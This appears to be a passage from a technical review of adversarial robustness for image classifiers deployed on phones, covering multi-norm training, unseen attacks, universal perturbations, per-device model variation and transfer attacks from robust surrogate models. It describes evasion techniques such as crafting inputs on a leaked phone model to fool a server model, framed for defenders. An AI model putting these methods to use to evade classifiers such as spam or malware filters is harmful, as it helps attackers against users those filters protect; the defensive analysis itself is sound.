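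Small networks don't seem to lose more ℓ∞ accuracy than large ones when trained to resist all three attacks. In the three-pass experiment, ResNet-18 lost 3.8 points and the WideResNet-70-16 lost 11.3. The larger network started 17.5 points ahead under ℓ∞ attacks and finished nine points ahead under all three. It may have needed more than three passes to adapt. When Jiang and Singh trained from scratch, however, a WideResNet-28-10 scored between 44.6% and 45.8% under all three attacks, hardly more than ResNet-18's 44.6%, although the WideResNet's training was shorter. ResNet-18 has several times as many weights as a phone-sized network, so a MobileNet could behave differently.

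### Patches, weather and new content

Croce and Hein also tested WideResNet-28-10 networks against attacks that none of the training methods had used. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Artificial fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Artificial snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
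| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Worst of eight attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |

Adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes protected well against warping and snow, poorly against patches, and hardly at all against JPEG changes. It made the network worse in fog. Training on two norms helped most against patches and JPEG changes, but an attacker who could choose among all eight attacks still defeated the network on 84% of images.

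Jiang and Singh's method scored higher on a similar set of six attacks, at 25.9% for ResNet-18 and 26.1% for the wider network. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the choice and strength of the attacks differed.

The attacker can also step outside the perturbation set simply by rotating the image. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves its edges, so some pixels change from dark to light even though a person sees the same object. Tramèr and Boneh's proof covers spatial changes as well as norm-bounded ones, so adding rotations to the training may make the model less robust to other perturbations.

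A sticker on an object is the physical version of a patch. The attacker can make its colours as strong as they like, but it has to work from different angles and in different light. These requirements, which have little to do with ε, make the attack harder to design than a digital one.

The attacker can create entirely new content, which no perturbation set around existing inputs covers. For example, a spammer can write a new message instead of altering an old one. Similarly, adding malicious code to a harmless PDF got around the verified malware detector. Whether the classifier catches new content depends on how well it learned the task.

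### One pattern for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to many different inputs. The attacker can prepare it without knowing what the camera will capture. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes earlier work in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera added such a pattern to every picture.

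*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a pattern that changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels and fooled an ordinary network on 93.7% of images. After five more passes of training on such patterns, a newly computed pattern still fooled the network on 76.2% of images.

Adversarial training should work better here than against attacks tailored to each image, for a mathematical reason:

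max over δ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≤ E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attacker who chooses a new perturbation δ for each image can cause an average loss at least as high as one who uses a single δ for all images. PGD training lowers the average loss from per-image perturbations, so it also limits the loss from a single shared one.

Mummadi and colleagues found that standard adversarial training protects well against universal patterns but considerably lowers clean accuracy. Their alternative divides each training batch into groups and computes one shared pattern per group. This takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD training but lowers accuracy less, because it trains the network against a weaker attacker. When the method lowered accuracy by at most 5%, the pattern had to be three times as large to fool an image classifier and five times as large to fool a network that labels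 street scenes. The patterns also became clearly visible.

But this protection depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) found that standard adversarial training gave no protection on CIFAR-10 against universal patterns that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels, more than such training usually covers. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an ImageNet network that withstood universal patterns after being trained on them.

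### One copied model for many devices

An input that fools one copy of a model fools every identical copy. In experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, adversarial training stopped 0% of attacks that moved from one device to another. They probably counted only inputs that had already fooled the first copy, and by that measure any defence that leaves the copies identical would score zero. Adversarial training still reduces the number of inputs that fool the first copy.

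Their remedy, VeilNN, gives each device a model with a slightly different structure and weights. At moderate settings, it stopped 49.19% of attacks on average and reduced accuracy by about three points. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, separates each row of weights into a length and a direction and adds random noise only to the direction. This stopped 68.68% of attacks. But an attack counted as successful only if it produced one particular wrong answer, which is harder to transfer than an arbitrary error.

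Both methods depend on keeping the original model secret. With VeilNN, attacks built on one device's model succeeded against other devices 45.51% of the time, while attacks built on the original succeeded 80.03% of the time. The other method, at its strongest setting, stopped 89.33% of attacks, but only 45.99% when the attacker had the original. An attacker might approximate the original by averaging many copies, since independent noise tends to cancel. Averaging 100 copies would reduce the noise to about a tenth.

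Putting different models on different devices would help a particular user more than it would hurt a spammer. If a message gets past 45% of filters, a spammer who sends it to a million phones still reaches about 450,000 people.

### Robust models as tools for attacking other models

Attacks built on adversarially trained networks transfer unusually well to other networks. Awad and colleagues built attacks on four small networks, including MobileNetV2, and tried them on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. The table shows results for attacks built on MobileNetV2 against four of the adversarially trained targets.

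| Target | No attack | Attack built on ordinary MobileNetV2 | Attack built on robust MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 57.15% | 43.45% | 6.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 61.05% | 47.45% | 8.00% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68.05% | 48.80% | 12.45% |
| ViT-Base | 68.15% | 57.00% | 19.60% |

Averaged over all pairs, robust targets were 13.16% accurate under attacks from robust networks and 48.09% accurate under attacks from ordinary ones. Ordinary targets were 26.58% and 32.88% accurate, respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar features, such as an animal's head and legs, so an attack on those features works against many networks.

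The accuracies are very low partly because the attacks changed pixels by up to 16/255, eight times the training limit. In earlier studies that kept to the training limit, robust networks withstood most transfer attacks, even those from other robust networks. The sources can still be compared because every attack had the same limit.

If a vendor puts a small robust model on the phone and a larger one on its server, an attacker can use the leaked small model to craft inputs against the larger one. The server is therefore less of an independent check than it seems. The vendor should attack the phone model and measure how often the resulting inputs also fool the server model. It should run the same test on new versions of the phone model, which may share the old one's weaknesses.

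Leaving the phone model without adversarial training would be a poor way to protect the server, because an attacker can download robust networks from public collections anyway, and the phone model itself would be easy to fool.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be worth having even if it only makes attacks harder, but computation is rarely the attacker's main difficulty. The age-estimation network described earlier takes 14.4 milliseconds per image on a phone. If an attack step takes three times as long, 1,000 steps would take about 43 seconds.

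Larger changes are a bigger problem for the attacker when a person will look at the input. If a universal pattern has to be three times as large, someone may notice that a photograph was altered. The same increase matters little on a web page element that nobody examines, or on a sticker over the lens of the attacker's own phone.

Extra effort deters attackers most when they gain little from each success and can't reuse the attack. In the security studies, robust training raised the effort needed for evasion up to 21 times for PDF malware and 10.6 times for Twitter spam. Suppose it raises the cost of an attack 21 times, from $20 to $420. That would deter someone who stands to gain $200 from a forged document, but not someone who stands to gain $10,000.

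A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per delivered message would have to reach 420,000 people instead of 20,000 to cover the cost. That is still a small fraction of the users of a filter installed on 100 million phones. Regular model updates could force the spammer to pay again if the old messages no longer work on the new model.
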